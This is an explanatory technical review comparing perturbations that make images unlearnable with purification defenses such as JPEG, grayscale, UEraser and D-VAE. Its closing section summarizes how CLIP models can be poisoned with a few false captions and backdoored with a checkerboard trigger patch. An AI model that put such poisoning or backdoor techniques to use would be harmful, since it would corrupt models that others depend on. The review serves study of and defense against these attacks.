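When every image has noise, there are no clean images to dilute it through mixing. Mixing weakens the noise, but a network can still use it to predict the mixed label, as it can with a faded backdoor patch.

These are the accuracies on clean test images for a ResNet-18 trained on error-minimizing CIFAR-10:

| Noise | Flips and crops | Cutout | CutMix | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
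| Class-wise, Huang and colleagues | 16.4% | 14.6% | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| Sample-wise, Huang and colleagues | 19.9% | 19.3% | 22.4% | 58.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 24.8% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 48.3% |

The class-wise results fit the prediction that mixup fails when it always weakens a perturbation and its label by the same proportion. CutMix also fails, and another of Huang and colleagues' experiments suggests that the pieces it pastes are often large enough to keep the shortcut. They put class-wise noise on only part of each image, at a random position. Accuracy was 19.2% when the noise covered a 16 × 16 square, a quarter of the picture, and 87.2% when it covered an 8 × 8 square.

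Mixup does better against sample-wise noise, probably because the owner fitted each perturbation to one image and it works less reliably when another image is blended in. Even so, 58.5% accuracy is far below the 95% that clean images give. The improvement also seems limited to error-minimizing noise. Against the six other older perturbations that Liu and colleagues tested, mixup never raised accuracy by more than three percentage points, and against one it lowered accuracy from 30.2% to 17.3%.

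### Grayscale removes colour patterns

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) proposed using ordinary compression instead. It offers the trainer three tools: grayscale, JPEG, and bit depth reduction, which allows fewer levels per colour value. Which one works depends on the perturbation. The main older types are:

- *Robust error-minimizing noise* comes from a surrogate that undergoes adversarial training.
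- *Targeted adversarial poisoning* uses a finished network to push each image towards the features of a wrong class, but keeps the correct label.
- *Self-ensemble protection* makes a similar perturbation with several surrogate models.
- *Neural tangent attacks* replace the surrogate with a mathematical approximation of very wide networks.
- *Autoregressive noise* needs no surrogate. A fixed formula computes each noise value from its neighbours.
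- *Synthetic noise* also needs no surrogate and consists of smooth blocks of colour.

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of them. The numbers after "JPEG" are quality settings, and lower settings compress more heavily.

| Perturbation | Flips and crops | Grayscale | JPEG 90 | JPEG 50 | JPEG 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 91.5% | 88.8% | 91.0% | 87.9% | 83.9% |
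| Error-minimizing | 24.8% | 89.2% | 25.8% | 55.1% | 80.9% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 23.2% | 69.4% | 67.2% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Targeted adversarial | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.1% | 78.7% | 83.1% |
| Self-ensemble | 8.9% | 9.6% | 12.2% | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| Neural tangent | 30.2% | 70.6% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 74.6% |
| Autoregressive | 17.6% | 38.4% | 53.5% | 86.5% | 83.4% |
| Synthetic | 23.9% | 82.8% | 26.2% | 34.7% | 79.3% |

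In grayscale, error-minimizing images train the network as well as clean grayscale images do. The usual conversion computes one brightness value per pixel from red, green and blue:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.$$

Suppose the noise adds 8 steps to red and subtracts 4 from green. The brightness then changes by $0.299 \times 8 - 0.587 \times 4 \approx 0.04$ steps, so the conversion removes almost all of the noise. If the noise instead adds 8 steps to all three colours, the pixel becomes 8 steps brighter and the conversion removes none of the noise.

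Grayscale fails completely against targeted adversarial poisoning and self-ensemble protection, so both must leave their signal in the brightness. This makes sense because adversarial perturbations imitate features that a network uses to recognize objects, and edges and textures remain visible without colour.

Yu and colleagues report a very different result for error-minimizing noise, with only 19.5% accuracy in grayscale. Their grayscale results for the other perturbations are much closer to those of Liu and colleagues (such as 21.5% for targeted adversarial poisoning and 62.4% for the robust variant), so the conversion is unlikely to be the cause. The two groups probably trained on different noise. Without any countermeasure, Yu and colleagues' noise held accuracy to 12.3%, about half of Liu and colleagues' 24.8%. The optimization can end in different patterns, and some may rely more on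 brightness than others. A copying error is also possible. Either way, a trainer can't rely on grayscale to remove error-minimizing noise.

### What JPEG removes

JPEG saves space by storing fine detail less precisely, which also damages faint noise. It works like this:

1. It converts red, green and blue into brightness $Y$ and two colour channels. Most programs then halve the width and height of the colour channels, which blurs fine colour patterns.
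2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to very fine. For a block $f(x,y)$, centred on zero, the strength of each pattern is

$$F(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16},$$

where $C(0) = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $C = 1$ otherwise. Higher values of $u$ and $v$ mean finer waves.

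3. It rounds each strength to a multiple of a step size $Q(u,v)$:

$$\hat{F}(u,v) = Q(u,v)\cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right).$$

4. It stores the rounded numbers compactly, without further loss. To display the image, a program reverses the steps.

Most of the damage happens in step 3. The standard table uses larger steps for finer waves, because people barely notice changes in them. The quality setting scales the whole table. At quality 50, common software uses the standard table unchanged. At quality 10 the steps are five times as large, up to a maximum of 255, and at quality 90 they are about a fifth as large.

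The table below applies this to brightness noise on a plain grey block. The noise has a height of 8 steps, the usual budget, and its waves run in both directions.

| Noise pattern | Height after JPEG 90 | JPEG 50 | JPEG 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole block brighter | 7.9 | 8 | 10 |
| Wave, 1 cycle per block | 8.3 | 8 | 0 |
| Wave, 2 cycles per block | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Wave, 3.5 cycles per block | 10 | 0 | 0 |

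Quality 90 removes almost nothing and can even make a pattern stronger by rounding up. Quality 50 removes the finer waves. Quality 10 also removes the broad wave, but not the even shift. In a real photograph, rounding removes the noise less cleanly because the picture has its own waves, and a little noise can make their strength round to the next multiple. Part of the noise then survives, mixed with rounding errors that are often larger than the noise.

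This fits the measurements fairly well. Targeted adversarial, self-ensemble and autoregressive noise lose most of their effect by quality 50, so they probably depend on fine detail. Error-minimizing noise still limits accuracy to 55.1% at that setting, and removing it requires quality 10. Synthetic noise is even harder to remove, as expected, because it consists of smooth blocks. Accuracy with it is only 54.0% at quality 20 but rises to 79.3% at quality 10.

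### What compression costs

JPEG compression at quality 10 lowers accuracy on clean data from 91.5% to 83.9%. Training on error-minimizing images compressed the same way gives 80.9%, so the compression itself accounts for most of the remaining gap to 91.5%. Converting images to grayscale lowers accuracy on clean data by only 2.6 points.

A trainer who knew the perturbation could often choose milder compression. For autoregressive noise, compression at quality 30 gives 87.6% accuracy, the same as training on clean images at that quality and four points more than quality 10. Finding the best setting requires some clean test images, because accuracy on the protected images is high even when the network is learning the shortcut.

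Compression can also reduce accuracy more than the noise does when only some of the images are noisy. With error-minimizing noise on a random 20% of CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues reached 94.4% accuracy without any countermeasure. Yu and colleagues compressed a dataset with the same share of noisy images and reached 85.0%. Even with noise on 80% of the images, accuracy was 86.9% without a countermeasure and 85.3% with JPEG compression. These figures come from different papers, but both groups trained a ResNet-18 that reached about 95% on fully clean data.

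Accuracy holds up because of the remaining clean images. Huang and colleagues got 84.3% by training on the clean 20% alone, so adding the noisy 80% contributed less than three points. Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. They found that the average training gradients of clean and perturbed images are nearly at right angles, so a small step that fits the noise hardly changes the loss on the clean images.

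If an owner perturbs every image of one class, the network learns the other classes normally but fails on that one, and the overall figure doesn't show the failure. Huang and colleagues trained a face recognizer on photographs of 10,575 people, adding noise to every photograph of 50 of them. It recognized clean pictures of those 50 people 16% of the time, and pictures of everyone else 86% of the time. Compressing the whole dataset to recover those 50 faces might make the recognizer less accurate on everyone else.

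### Training on the version with the highest loss

UEraser (2023) applies MaxUp's rule to unlearnable images by training on whichever distorted copy of each image has the highest loss. A low loss probably means that the shortcut survived the distortion, so the copy with the highest loss is the most likely to make the network use the object instead. The distortions are cloud-like changes in brightness, a random standard augmentation, and channel shuffling, which swaps the red, green and blue values. In Liu and colleagues' tests, channel shuffling alone raised accuracy on error-minimizing images to 57.6% but did nothing against adversarial poisoning.

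Published results for UEraser vary widely. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) reports that it is far more effective against adversarial poisoning and autoregressive noise than two earlier papers found. For error-minimizing noise, its result lies between the two earlier ones. All these results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

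| Perturbation | Yu and colleagues, 2024 | Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2023 | Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 67.1% | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 55.8% | 51.1% | 88.4% |
| Autoregressive | 49.1% | 74.2% | 89.4% |

Training time may explain part of the gap. Dang, Sura and Xiong trained for 200 epochs and picked the highest-loss copy during the first 50. Yu and colleagues' standard schedule for CIFAR-10 has only 60 epochs, which may be too few for such heavily distorted images. The order of the distortions also affects accuracy. On error-minimizing images, Dang, Sura and Xiong measured 69.2% accuracy when the brightness change came before the channel shuffling, and 83.9% with the best order.

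Their own method, published in October 2026, searches for suitable distortions automatically. They first train a surrogate on the protected images until it relies on the shortcut, and then freeze it. Next, they look for a sequence of distortions $T_\theta$ that makes the surrogate fail but leaves the picture recognizable:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(T_\theta(x)), y\big) - \lambda_1 \|\phi(T_\theta(x)) - \phi(x)\|^2 - \lambda_2 \|T_\theta(x) - x\|^2.$$

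Here $f$ is the surrogate, and $\phi$ gives the features of a second network trained on ImageNet. The two penalties limit the change in features and in pixels. The method chooses from up to 18 distortions, including blur and grayscale. During the search, it applies all of them and takes a weighted average of the results, so it can use gradients to adjust the weights.

The benefit of the gradients is doubtful. On error-minimizing images, the method reached 80.0% with a ResNet-18, compared with 77.3% for random choices from the same set. On two other networks the difference was less than 0.2 points. The gap was larger against neural tangent noise, at 85.9% to 80.3%, but the comparison may not be fair. The method's search included grayscale, which is quite effective against this noise on its own, and random choice may not have included it. The random-choice figures are identical to those from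 the earlier experiment, in which the search did not include grayscale.

A sequence found for one perturbation can also fail on another. The sequence for error-minimizing noise gave only 22.1% on autoregressive noise, where random choice gave 48.0%. The results for targeted adversarial poisoning, 80.0% and 77.3%, exactly match those for error-minimizing noise, which is probably a copying error. UEraser beat the new method on all six perturbations in the ResNet-18 tests, so automatic search hasn't yet improved on UEraser's three well-chosen distortions.

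Blur may need a different remedy. A perturbation called CUDA blurs each image with a filter specific to its class, and grayscale and JPEG compression leave much of that blur in place. Sharpening each image by a random amount should weaken the link between blur and class, though it would also exaggerate any noise. However, CUDA is nearly useless under the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Liu and colleagues measured 87.5% accuracy at that limit with only flips and crops as countermeasures, so an owner who relies on blur has to accept a larger change to the images.

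### Stopping before the network learns the noise

Staged training, the method of Dang, Hu and colleagues, uses the few epochs in which the network still learns real features. After each epoch, it measures how tightly the images of each class cluster in the network's last hidden layer. Noise produces tight clusters unusually early, so if the clusters are too tight, the method returns to the previous epoch's network and lowers the learning rates, starting with the early layers.

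This alone gave 58.6% accuracy on error-minimizing images with a ResNet-18. Adding random colour changes and occasional grayscale raised that to 80.2%, and a final round of fine-tuning brought it to 87.1%. The table compares the complete method with others on error-minimizing images, averaged over six types of network.

| Training method | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.5% | 0.7 hours |
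| Adversarial training | 78.7% | 5.3 hours |
| Purification with a diffusion model | 81.1% | 2.2 hours |
| UEraser | 84.6% | 1.5 hours |
| Staged training, complete | 88.5% | 3.6 hours |

Accuracy on clean data stayed at 93%. Results on other perturbations varied more. The complete method averaged 68.6% on adversarial poisoning, and 46.6% with a DenseNet.

Dang, Hu and colleagues also considered a data owner who anticipates the method. They report that the noise still protects poorly when the owner computes it using the same colour changes or the staged training itself. This is better evidence than most papers in this area offer. However, differentiating through a training process that repeatedly returns to an earlier state is difficult, so the noise may have failed partly because the owner's attempt was weak.

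### Rebuilding the images

A trainer can also pass the images through a network that rebuilds them without the noise. Yu and colleagues do this with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty limits how much information the code can hold, much as the quality setting does in JPEG. At equal image quality, training on the rebuilt images gave higher test accuracy than training on JPEG images.

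Their explanation is that the limit hits strong shortcuts hardest. For a feature whose class averages lie $2\delta$ apart, with spread $\sigma$ and $r = \delta/\sigma$, they prove that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+r^2) - \ln 2 \;\le\; \text{KL} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+r^2).$$

In the invented example above, the object feature has $r = 0.5$ and takes at most 0.11 to encode, while the noise feature has $r = 2$ and takes between 0.11 and 0.80. The consistency that makes the noise useful to a classifier therefore also means it takes more capacity to encode. Real images don't consist of independent bell curves, so the example gives a reason to expect this effect but doesn't guarantee it.

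The complete method, D-VAE, adds a second decoder that predicts the noise $\hat{p}$ from the class label and the code. Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|(x - \hat{x}) - \hat{p}\|^2 + \lambda \max(\text{KL}, \text{target}),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image. With a low target, the rebuilt image is blurry and most of the noise ends up in the difference $x - \hat{x}$. The second decoder learns the part of that difference that is typical of the class, and the trainer subtracts its prediction from the original image. A second round with a higher target subtracts what remains and rebuilds the images in better quality. Without the first round, accuracy on synthetic noise fell from 91.2% to 66.8%.

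Yu and colleagues compare D-VAE with AVATAR (2023), which uses a diffusion model. As the model adds random noise to an image and removes it again, the owner's perturbation tends to disappear too. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Images | JPEG | AVATAR | D-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.5% | 89.6% | 93.3% |
| Error-minimizing | 85.6% | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| Targeted adversarial | 85.0% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
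| Synthetic | 79.9% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| Average of eight perturbations | 82.6% | 84.7% | 90.0% |

On clean images, D-VAE costs 1.3 points, compared with 9.1 for JPEG. It needs no clean data, only the protected images and their labels.

D-VAE's advantage on larger images is less certain. On 100 classes of ImageNet, Yu and colleagues report an average of 75.0% for D-VAE and 64.2% for the best of the three simple compressions. But two of the four results behind the 64.2% average match their CIFAR-100 results exactly, so they are probably copying errors. The other two average 72.8%, compared with 75.7% for D-VAE on the same perturbations. Simple compression may therefore be only about three points worse.

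AVATAR's main weakness is that its diffusion model needs clean training images. In this comparison, the model was trained on clean CIFAR-10 and then used to clean the protected version of the same dataset. Someone with that much clean data could train the classifier on it directly.

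## Which unlearnable perturbations survive augmentation and compression?

Several newer perturbations survive CutMix and mixup almost completely, but heavy JPEG compression restores most of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 for nearly all of them. The exception is FUSE, a 2026 method, though a network trained on its heavily compressed images still reaches 54.6% accuracy. Perturbations seem to protect larger images better.

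The newer designs work in different ways. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Meng, Yi and colleagues, 2024) hides a second picture inside each photograph. Perturbation-induced linearization (PIL), by Liu and colleagues, needs only a linear classifier to generate its perturbations. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents MI-UE, which makes all images of a class look alike to a network. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) spreads the perturbation over coarse and fine detail.

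The table shows accuracy on clean test images for a ResNet-18 trained on protected CIFAR-10, so low accuracy means the protection held. Each newer method's results come from the paper that introduced it. For the two older methods, the robust error-minimizing noise results come from Liu and colleagues, and the one-pixel shortcut results come from Meng and colleagues.

| Perturbation | No extra step | CutMix | Mixup | JPEG 50 | JPEG 10 | Clean images, JPEG 10 |
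|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error-minimizing (2022) | 23.2% | 24.5% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| One-pixel shortcut (2022) | 16.5% | 83.9% | 34.9% | 57.0% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| Deep hiding (2024) | 10.1% | 10.8% | 10.1% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| PIL (2026) | 12.9% | 10.8% | 11.1% | 50.9% | 76.7% | 83.9% |
| MI-UE (2026) | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.8% | not reported | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| FUSE (2026) | 9.4% | 13.1% | 14.4% | 25.4% | 54.6% | 82.2% |

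The JPEG figures for FUSE also reflect the effect of a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, "mixup" blends two images but keeps only one of their labels.

### Noise that allows for crops and adversarial training

Robust error-minimizing noise was an early attempt to plan for the trainer's countermeasures. As Meng and colleagues describe it, the method adds adversarial training and expectation over transformation to the ordinary error-minimizing loop. The owner solves

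$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\max_{\|a\|\le\varepsilon_a} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(t(x_i+\delta_i)+a),\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

Here $t$ is a random crop or flip, and $a$ is the small change that an adversarial trainer would add to raise the loss. The owner looks for noise $\delta_i$ that keeps the loss low despite both. Liu and colleagues report that this takes about 15 hours for CIFAR-10, compared with 27 minutes for ordinary error-minimizing noise.

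The noise withstands the countermeasures it was designed to resist, within limits. When the trainer used adversarial training with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 85.9% for ordinary error-minimizing noise. At 8/255, accuracy rose to 82.7%, and the noise no longer protected the data. Zhu, Miao and colleagues found nearly the same accuracies (39.5% and 86.0%).

Preparing for crops and adversarial changes didn't help against compression. Even light JPEG compression, which ordinary error-minimizing noise survives, undoes most of the protection.

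### Planning for grayscale and JPEG

An owner can easily prepare for grayscale conversion by changing all three colour channels by the same amount. This leaves one free value per pixel instead of three, but that seems to be enough. Deep hiding holds accuracy to 10.3% in grayscale and PIL holds it to 17.0%, although neither includes grayscale in its objective. PIL also holds accuracy to 10.9% when the colour channels are swapped, which suggests that much of its signal is the same in all three.

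JPEG is harder because of its rounding step. A rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the owner no direction in which to improve the noise. A common solution replaces rounding with a smooth approximation, such as

$$\text{round}(z) + \big(z - \text{round}(z)\big)^3,$$

and computes gradients through that.

*Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) builds a differentiable JPEG step of this kind into its method. The method adds one fixed pattern to all images of a class, so that authorized users can subtract it, and a watermark that still identifies the owner after the subtraction. The paper reports that the JPEG step makes both the watermark and the perturbation much more robust.

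However, a trainer could find a pattern shared by a whole class by averaging the class's images. Averaging 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of one class would blur the objects into a smooth background, with random variation of only about one colour step per pixel. A fine pattern that shifts pixels by 8 steps would stand out clearly, and the trainer could subtract it.

Small images also limit how much the owner can gain by planning for JPEG. On a plain grey block of 8 × 8 pixels, only nine of JPEG's 64 brightness patterns survive quality 10 if each has a height of 8 steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 16 blocks of this size. A 224 × 224 image, the usual size for ImageNet, has 784, which leaves far more room for broad shapes that compression preserves.

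### Hiding a desk in a picture of a snake

Meng and colleagues reason that shapes withstand processing better than noise. They choose a text prompt and an outline for each class, such as a desk, and use Stable Diffusion to generate matching pictures. A second network hides these pictures in the owner's photographs, and a final step clips the changes to 8/255. The owner can hide the same picture in every image of a class, as in the table above, or use pictures with the same outline but different textures. In one example, a network trained on the altered photographs focused on the hidden desk instead of the visible snake.

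The method resists all the mixing and cutting augmentations tested, and UEraser reaches only 20.5% against it. JPEG compression does defeat it on CIFAR-10, probably in part because the training objective keeps the coarse part of each photograph close to the original so that people won't notice the change. This leaves the hidden picture mostly in the fine detail, which JPEG discards first.

The protection was much stronger on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With JPEG compression at quality 50, accuracy was 10.2%, compared with 69.4% for clean images. At quality 10, it was 25.1%, compared with 56.8%. Adversarial training was the best countermeasure, giving 42.1% accuracy, close to the 48.2% that clean images gave under the same training.

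Meng and colleagues emphasize average accuracy over 14 kinds of training and processing, which is 33.0% on CIFAR-10 for deep hiding and 39.2% for the best rival. This average overstates the method's advantage, since a trainer needs only one treatment that works. Under the treatment that works best against each, accuracy reaches 84.0% for deep hiding and 84.6% for synthetic noise, which is practically no difference.

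### A linear classifier and 40 seconds

PIL takes 40.5 seconds for the whole of CIFAR-10. The owner first trains a linear classifier $f$, which only computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each class, on the clean images. The owner then freezes it and adjusts each perturbation in 30 steps to minimize

$$\lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\delta),\,y\big) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big),$$

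with $\lambda = 0.9$, and uploads $x - \delta$. The cross-entropy term makes the perturbation predict the label by itself. The other term makes the uploaded image uninformative to the linear classifier, so a network has less reason to use the object.

PIL is less robust to JPEG compression in Liu and colleagues' own results than their description of it as strongly robust suggests. Accuracy is 35.3% at quality 90 and rises steadily as compression gets heavier. Synthetic noise, which takes 2.5 seconds to make, protects better at every setting from 90 to 20 (at quality 50, accuracy is 34.7%, compared with 50.9% for PIL). PIL's advantage over synthetic noise is against grayscale conversion, which raises accuracy to 82.8% when synthetic noise is used.

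Models trained on PIL images reach 79.3% accuracy with adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, close to the 80.6% from clean images. Liu and colleagues still count this as a "practical victory" for the perturbations because adversarial training takes so much computation. But JPEG compression at quality 10 reaches 76.7% and takes very little.

They also propose that unlearnable images work by making networks behave more like linear models. As evidence, they show that networks trained on half-perturbed data are easier to fool with a one-step attack, which exploits locally linear behaviour. This held for all eight perturbations they tested, though vulnerability to the attack is only an indirect measure of linearity. Zhu, Miao and colleagues object that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable images still reach over 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while deep networks fall to about 10%. They add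 that some effective perturbations, including autoregressive noise, are not easy for a linear classifier to separate.

### Making every truck look the same

Zhu, Miao and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on mutual information. This quantity measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $Z$ be a network's features for a clean image and $Z'$ its features for the protected version. Then

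$$I(Z, Z') = H(Z') - H(Z' \mid Z),$$

where $H(Z')$ is the uncertainty about $Z'$, and $H(Z' \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. If all protected trucks have nearly the same features, $H(Z')$ is small and the features can carry little information about the original pictures. MI-UE therefore adjusts the pixels to pull the features of each class together and push different classes apart. The supporting theorem treats the remaining uncertainty as fixed, although changing the perturbation can also change it.

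The evidence for the mutual-information explanation is weaker than it looks. Loss of accuracy and loss of mutual information have a rank correlation of 0.78 across ten kinds of perturbation, but these include random noise, which has no effect, and MI-UE, which was designed to reduce mutual information. For the eight older methods alone, the correlation is 0.57, which could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.15).

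MI-UE protects data well against adversarial training. At a budget of 6/255, it held accuracy to 45.6%, compared with 87.5% for clean images, and at 8/255 to 70.6%, compared with 85.1%. Purification defeats it, with accuracy reaching 84.9% after D-VAE, 86.2% after AVATAR, and more than 80% at every JPEG quality tested between 8 and 30. Zhu, Miao and colleagues concede that this vulnerability may be inherent to unlearnable examples.

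### Spreading the signal over all frequencies

FUSE addresses the weakness that JPEG exploits. Cai and colleagues show that a low-pass filter alone raises accuracy from 13.5% to 54.2% for synthetic noise, so that noise depends heavily on fine detail. Their remedy is to train a small network that generates the perturbations while parts of the signal are missing:

1. Add the current perturbation to the image and convert the result into waves of different frequencies.
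2. Delete a random band of neighbouring frequencies and convert the rest back into an image.
3. Adjust the generator so that a surrogate classifier still gets a low loss on what remains.
4. Reward perturbations whose energy is spread widely over the frequencies, and train the coarse and fine parts of the image to produce matching predictions.

The random deletion matters most. With all the parts in place, accuracy after low-pass filtering was 10.1%, and without the deletion it was 57.4%.

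FUSE holds accuracy near random at JPEG quality 90 (11.0%) and roughly so at 80 (12.9%), but accuracy climbs to 25.4% at quality 50 and 54.6% at quality 10. At quality 10, FUSE is no better than *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024), which held accuracy to 54.8% in the same test. Cai and colleagues' claim of near-random accuracy "across a wide range of JPEG quality levels" fits the ImageNet subset better. Accuracy there stayed between 2.8% and 9.5% at all nine settings, compared with 55% to 62% for clean images.

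The most surprising result is 12.2% after D-VAE, because D-VAE restored at least 84% for every other perturbation mentioned here that researchers have tested against it. FUSE is also a class-wise method, and D-VAE looks specifically for noise that is typical of a class. Cai and colleagues probably took their comparison figures from earlier work and ran the defenses only on their own images, so a mistake in that run would be hard to notice. Their D-VAE figures for clean images and error-minimizing noise exactly match those of Zhu, Miao and colleagues, and all five of their comparison figures for another defense, orthogonal projection, exactly match those of Meng and colleagues.

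### One pixel

With the one-pixel shortcut, the owner changes a single pixel in each image, using the same position and colour for the whole class. Most perturbations survive CutMix and fail against adversarial training, but this one does the opposite. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 gives an accuracy of only 9.4% in the tests by Meng and colleagues and 11.1% in those by Cai and colleagues, because the pixel can change by far more than this budget. CutMix largely undoes the perturbation, with accuracies of 83.9% and 76.4% respectively. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, gives 86.9%.

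Cutout also works, although the usual 16 × 16 square, which may hang over the edge of the image, covers a given pixel only about 6% to 25% of the time. Accuracy rose to 61.7% in one set of tests and 89.7% in the other. Removing the pixel from a minority of images is apparently enough to make the network learn the objects, which supports the broken-shortcut explanation for CutMix's success against backdoors. Mixup fades the pixel together with its label and reaches only 33% to 35% accuracy.

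### When only some images are protected

These results assume that the owner perturbs the whole training set. In practice, a company collects photographs from many people, few of whom protect them. Liu and colleagues trained a network on the clean 40% of CIFAR-10 and reached 88.6% accuracy. Adding the other 60%, protected with PIL, raised accuracy to 89.7%. The 30,000 protected images added only about one point, but they did not impair what the network learned from the clean images.

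This fits their finding that clean and protected gradients are nearly at right angles. If the angle is exactly 90 degrees and $\alpha$ is the protected share, one small training step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on clean images by

$$\Delta L_{\text{clean}} \approx -\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_{\text{clean}}\|^2.$$

Training progresses more slowly on the clean images but still in the right direction. However, the assumption fails at the start of training. For PIL, the cosine between the two gradients was 0.56 after one epoch and fell to 0.03 by the third. For targeted adversarial poisoning, it stayed above 0.9 for three epochs. Networks therefore do learn something from protected images early on, which fits the earlier finding that they learn real features first.

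An image owner who wants to ruin the company's model will fail, but one who only wants to make their own pictures useless for training can succeed, especially by protecting every image of a class. When Cai and colleagues protected all the bird images in CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to nearly zero only on birds. Huang and colleagues found a similar result in their face-recognition test.

Processing can also make protected images useful for training again when they are mixed with clean ones. With low-pass filtering, a model trained on only the clean tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 75.5% accuracy. Adding the other nine tenths raised accuracy to 83.3% when those images carried error-minimizing noise, but only to 77.8% when they were protected with FUSE.

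### Can any perturbation resist all processing?

Liu and colleagues think not. An unlearnable image has to keep its visible features, so they expect that models will always find some way to learn from it. People can still recognize the object, which means that the information is there. For perturbations within a budget $\varepsilon$, adversarial training even offers a general method:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) \;\le\; \max_{\|a\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta+a).$$

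The inequality holds because the trainer's change $a$ can cancel $\delta$ exactly. A network with a low worst-case loss on the protected images must therefore have a low loss on the originals. Cai and colleagues report only 10.8% accuracy for FUSE under adversarial training, compared with 85.0% for clean images. The clean accuracy suggests that the trainer's budget was about 8/255, the same as the owner's. The result for FUSE is consistent with the inequality, since training may fail to reach a low worst-case loss, but it needs independent confirmation.

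A trainer can also start from a model that already recognizes objects. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned part of a pretrained CLIP model on FUSE images, its accuracy rose from 79.2% to 86.2%, compared with 90.5% after fine-tuning on clean images.

Perturbations may still help the data owner, because the trainer has to find a treatment that works, and without clean test images it is hard to tell whether one has. The treatments can also reduce accuracy on clean images. In the tests by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, adversarial training at 8/255 lowered it from 94.5% to 85.1%, and heavy JPEG compression lowered it slightly more. On larger images, deep hiding and FUSE withstand even heavy compression. A company with plenty of unprotected photographs may leave the protected ones out, which is all that many owners want.

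The evidence supports this limited goal better than a claim of lasting protection. The strongest results for FUSE come from the paper that introduced it, and every other method in the table has failed on CIFAR-10 against at least one treatment that takes little compute. A trainer can also keep a downloaded photograph until a better purifier appears, while the owner can no longer change the perturbation in that copy.

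## Can augmentation protect image-text models during pretraining?

In a small test on an image-text model, ordinary augmentation such as random cropping removed most of the attacker's success by itself. Defenses that also change or filter the image-caption pairs work better against large numbers of poisoned examples, though they can reduce accuracy. The main tests used at most three million pairs, less than 1% of the 400 million used to train the original CLIP.

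### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) trains two networks together. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns each caption into a list of the same length. The model scales every list to length 1, so the inner product $\langle z^I, z^T\rangle$ of an image and a caption is their cosine similarity. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, pulls every image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other $N-1$ captions:

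$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle z_j^I, z_j^T\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle z_k^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau}}.$$

The first sum measures how well the model picks the right caption for each image, and the second how well it picks the right image for each caption. The temperature $\tau$, which the model also learns, controls how much small differences in similarity count.

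Researchers test the trained model in two ways. For *zero-shot* classification, they write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and choose the one closest to the image. For a *linear probe*, they keep the image encoder fixed and train a linear classifier on its outputs for labeled images.

### A few false captions are enough

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP models trained on Conceptual Captions, a set of three million captioned web images. To make a model label a particular photograph "basketball", the attacker adds that photograph to the training data several times, each time with a different caption about basketball. The attacker can copy these captions from the dataset.

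With three false pairs among the three million, the attack succeeded 40% of the time in zero-shot classification with 1,000 possible classes. That estimate comes from only 32 models, so the true rate could be between about 24% and 59%. On a set of 15 million images, 15 false pairs worked 20% of the time. For a backdoor, the attacker put a 16 × 16 checkerboard patch on 300 different images and gave them false captions. The model then gave patched test images the attacker's label about half the time.

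The attacker has to vary the captions because the model can fit a false image-caption pair in two ways. It can move the image's embedding towards the caption's, which the attacker wants, or move the caption's embedding towards the image's. When many different captions are paired with the same image, moving the image's embedding is easier than moving all of the captions'.

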